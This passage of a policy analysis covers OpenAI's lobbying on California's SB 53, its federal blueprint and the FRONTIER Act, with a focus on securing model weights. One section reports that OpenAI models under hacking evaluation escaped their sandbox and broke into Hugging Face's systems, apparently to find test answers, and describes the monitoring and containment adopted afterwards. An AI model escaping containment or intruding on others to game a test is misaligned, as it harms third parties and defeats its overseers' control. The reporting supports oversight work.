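The phrase "Controls on model weights—if any", from the same passage, refers to restrictions on American companies sending their weights to other countries. Lehane wanted any such restrictions to leave room for American models to spread faster than Chinese ones. The words "if any" express doubt about limiting where a company may run its models, not reluctance to protect the weights.

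### The letter to Governor Newsom

By August 2025 SB 53 was moving through the California legislature, and OpenAI made a more modest request. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice or entered "a safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of its models.

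Lehane gave mostly the same reasons as Kwon. He wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, and wrote that federal and European bodies could do testing that "a state simply cannot do", because it requires sensitive information and national security expertise. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) also asked California to spare small companies, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". SB 53 already largely did this, because its main duties applied only to developers above a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million a year.

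A developer that signed the EU Code would have accepted stronger duties to protect model weights than SB 53 contains, but it would have owed them to the European Commission whatever California did. Accepting the Code in place of SB 53 would therefore have gained California no security, and the state would have lost the published plan and its power to penalize a company for breaking it. Under Lehane's test, a company also only had to sign the Code, not keep to it, so a signatory with poor security would still have counted as compliant in California.

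The federal route required less of companies than California did. OpenAI's commitment to CAISI, as Lehane described it, was to evaluate models' "national security-related capabilities". These evaluations measure what a model can do, so a model could pass them even if its weights were poorly protected. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could therefore have met California's requirement on weights through an agreement that did not mention them.

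SB 53 contains a narrower version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The federal document must be at least as strict as the state law and be intended to address catastrophic risk, so a company could not qualify just by signing an agreement.

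### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

Kwon later said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports both his account and that of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the bill. Calvin said the letter to Newsom sought to "gut" SB 53 by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on evaluations. The two were already in dispute because OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin in its litigation with Elon Musk.

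The evidence favors Kwon's account of OpenAI's formal position on SB 53. The California State Assembly's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, the month Newsom signed the bill, lists every organization that had registered a position. It lists Anthropic as a supporter and several technology trade associations as opponents, with OpenAI in neither group. Lehane's letter did not name SB 53. Wiener had written to OpenAI and other companies in July asking for their views, and most executives stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty (2025), a technology newsletter.

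Calvin's description of the letter's effect is also fair, because SB 53 was the main California bill on frontier models that summer and the exemption would have released OpenAI from its requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* discussed the letter as part of the industry's response to SB 53 and reported that critics were raising most of their objections privately, in Wiener's office. There is no public record of what OpenAI said there, if anything.

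Published accounts disagree about OpenAI's position on the bill. Government Technology called OpenAI one of its "largest and most vocal opponents", while the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, thought the company had signaled "soft support". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had lobbied against the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047.

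OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, whose account best fits the documents despite its headline. OpenAI never registered as an opponent, but it asked for an exemption that would have meant the law barely applied to it. When the company described itself as a supporter of SB 53 in August 2026, Calvin called that description "a little funny".

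## The case for mandatory federal rules modelled on state laws

By the time Calvin made that remark, OpenAI had stopped asking California for an exemption and wanted Congress to adopt the core of California's law for the whole country. OpenAI set out this position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), a nine-page blueprint for a federal law. Lehane had proposed a voluntary partnership for companies in March 2025, but in the blueprint OpenAI wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments".

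### How reverse federalism would work

Under reverse federalism, states pass matching laws, Congress adopts what they have in common, and the federal law then displaces the state versions. OpenAI considered the first step well advanced because SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already share most of their requirements. Lehane (2026) added in a July 15 post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that matching state laws could create "a de facto national standard" before Congress acted.

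Kwon had also asked for a single federal policy in the 2024 letter, but the rules would now bind companies and would in effect start from what the states had written.

The plan is hard to square with OpenAI's description of the states as "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that usually means they try different policies to see which works. In July Lehane wanted all the states to adopt the same core rules, and he warned that additions would lead to "policy creep". He was more open to changes by September 9, when he wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

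### What the blueprint would require for weights

Weight security is one of seven elements that OpenAI wants a federal law to include at a minimum. The provision is one sentence long: "Companies should implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights."

Read literally, the sentence goes further than any state law in force, because it would require the protections themselves and not only a plan for them. But it doesn't specify how strong the protections must be. It may also be only a loose paraphrase of California's clause, since OpenAI presented the seven elements as building on what the states had already agreed.

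The reporting provision is broader than the state laws in one respect. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents, including "unauthorized access to sensitive model weights", even if nobody was killed or injured. However, OpenAI limited the duty to incidents "involving deployed models". A company could argue that this excludes the theft of an unreleased model, which may be the one a foreign intelligence service most wants.

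OpenAI also proposed that an independent auditor examine each large developer every year, and that assessors certified by CAISI periodically review subjects including "frontier model security". Those assessors could judge whether a company's security was good enough, which the Illinois audit does not do, but CAISI would first have to write the standards.

Once the federal framework was in place, Congress would "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their role in areas such as youth protection, energy and AI education. Since the federal framework covers weight security, a state presumably could not set a stricter standard for it.

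### Lehane's reasons and the limits he set

Lehane's main reason for mandatory rules was the speed of AI development. He wrote in September that AI already accelerates parts of AI research, and that safeguards have to be in law before the technology outpaces the institutions that govern it. He also objected that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules", a job he thought elected governments should do. His other reason was commercial, that people who do not trust AI will be slow to adopt it.

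None of this is specifically about theft. A better argument for requiring companies to protect model weights, which Lehane did not make, is that a company with poor security suffers only part of the harm when someone steals its model. Others suffer the rest, so a company that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on security.

He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models, leaving out startups and most researchers. He also wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". This concern is valid for weight security, because a duty to secure all weights would amount to a ban on publishing them. The blueprint avoids this by covering only "unreleased" weights.

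In the July post, Lehane did not want states to "manage significant national security risks" or carry out highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts could do better. His core elements for state laws were a published safety framework, incident reports and audits. He listed "strong security standards" only for federal law. OpenAI would therefore probably still object if a state wrote its own standard for protecting weights from foreign spies.

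### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well several models, at least one of them unreleased, could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

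California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI disclosed its role anyway, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. It also said it had contacted law enforcement, which it had not done in 2023.

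OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the safeguards that followed. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It isolated riskier work more strictly from the internet, so that a single compromised service should not be enough to give access to it. It also expanded the automated monitoring of what models do and how they reason. If staff cannot rule out the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

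OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If so, the weakness was in how the company tested models rather than how it served them to customers.

### From keeping thieves out to keeping models in

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In the request, quoted by Engadget, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls".

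In the six measures of May 2024, OpenAI treated model weights as valuable files that someone might steal. By August 2026, it was also worried about what a model might do from inside OpenAI's network. In a later account of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI listed unauthorized actions by the model as a separate risk from malicious users, both during development and after release.

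The two problems overlap. Limits on outgoing traffic hinder a thief as well as an escaping model, and a model that can break out of a network might be able to copy its own weights out too. But a system that watches models will not notice an employee with a valid password copying a file. The requests therefore differ a good deal in how much they would do about theft:

| What OpenAI requested in 2026 | Main purpose | Effect on theft of weights |
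|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased weights (June) | Keeping thieves out | Direct |
| Reports of unauthorized access to weights (June) | Alerting the government | Only after a theft |
| Outside assessments of model security (June) | Finding weaknesses | Indirect |
| Monitoring during training and evaluation (August) | Catching models that attack others | Small |
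| Stronger cybersecurity throughout development (August) | Keeping models in | Partial, because some controls serve both purposes |
| Prompt notice to organizations that a model has broken into (September) | Warning victims | None |

In the passages that Engadget and The Next Web quoted, OpenAI did not ask California to drop the injury condition from its rule on stolen weights.

California had little time to act, because its legislative session ended ten days after the request and the next one begins on December 7. SB 53 appears to be unchanged as of early December. Lehane's September post endorsed four other California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 deals with children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 with the screening of orders for synthetic genes. All four had passed the legislature,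 and Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto them. None sets a standard for protecting weights, although assessors and auditors might look at a company's security.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

Two days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In language close to California's, the draft would require a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer uses cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

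The rules around that clause are stronger than California's. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the developer would have 15 days to report it to CAISI. Auditors licensed by CAISI would judge twice a year whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. A developer that broke the rules on frameworks and reporting could face penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation.

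Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, called this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He thought one of its main advantages was that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the safety frameworks that developers publish. He noted that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a document that describes its practices only in cursory terms. But he also found a gap in the audit rules, because a developer that hired an auditor and gave it access to its records might not have to act on the findings.

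Bullock's larger objection was to preemption. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempts laws of general application and rules about what happens once a model is in use, but Bullock expected courts to read the ban broadly. He thought it would probably invalidate parts of Texas and Colorado law that have little to do with catastrophic risk. He considered it worse that the ban would block laws states might otherwise pass through 2029 as the risks grew. He would have accepted a bill that displaced only the state laws it replaced, but judged this one "net-negative" as written. Roll Call (2026) noted that preemption had already brought Trahan significant pushback.

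On July 23 the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Weight security would presumably come under the frameworks, as it did in the draft. The bill's limit on the states is narrower than the draft's.

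In July Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support", but stopped short of endorsing it. By mid-September OpenAI had endorsed the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December, Congress had still not passed the FRONTIER Act.

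### Objections to the federal plan

The most practical objection is that Congress can preempt state laws much faster than CAISI can build a working replacement. Khan (2026) made this argument for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint. Many of the federal duties depend on tests, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. If preemption came first, there would for a time be neither state laws nor a working federal replacement.

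OpenAI's answer, in the blueprint, is that preemption would come after the federal framework is "in place". That could mean that Congress has passed the framework or that it works, and Khan's argument is about that difference. The June draft in Congress could leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. Its ban on state laws has no delayed start, but CAISI would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The framework and audit duties would expire three years after enactment, on the same day as the ban.

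Congress could mostly avoid the problem for weight security by copying the state clause and bringing it into force on the day it displaced the state laws, since large developers already have to publish plans in California. The outside security assessments would take longer, and Khan's warning fully applies to them.

Khan also objected that the federal evaluator could not stop a release. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, "not [...] approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a heavy workload would weaken the check. Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days later, in which the government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI argued in defence of its design that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise,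 not "a single institutional gatekeeper", and that developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and their response. Khan accepted the value of not letting one government office decide what a company may release, but thought disclosure was too weak a safeguard against a catastrophe.

A power to block releases would do little to prevent theft, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training ends, while evaluators are still testing the model. Security has to be in place before then, which is a reason to value the blueprint's separate duty to protect weights more than its evaluation.

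Others worry that the rules would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August requests would push costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI replies that the duties would fall only on the few richest laboratories. This helps a startup until it can compete with them, at which point, Khan wrote, audits and evaluations work like a "tollbooth". The effect on startups depends largely on where Congress sets the threshold. In the June draft, the duty to publish a framework starts at $500 million in annual revenue, but the duty to report incidents starts at $50 million. The lower figure seems reasonable because reporting a theft is a small burden.

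### Brockman's donations and the Illinois liability bill

Some critics doubt OpenAI's support for state laws because of its president's political donations. Greg Brockman is a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants a national framework to override state AI laws. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which OpenAI supports. In September, Bores, Wiener and an Illinois legislator called on AI companies to form a safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported. Five days later, Lehane proposed that the laboratories write shared standards.

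Brockman's donations are his own and not evidence of company policy. Both he and the company favor a federal law that displaces state ones. OpenAI says states should keep legislating until Congress acts, and its endorsements in California fit that policy.

The company's position on liability is harder to reconcile with the blueprint. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for catastrophes involving their models, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In June OpenAI wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". The two statements are compatible in a narrow sense, because the bill's shield has conditions, but Khan called the blueprint's line "a stance rather than a standard".

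The Illinois bill matters for weight security because the threat of lawsuits is one of the few things that might push a company to do more than its published plan requires. If a terrorist used stolen weights to kill a hundred people, a developer that had been careless but not reckless about security could presumably have claimed the bill's protection.
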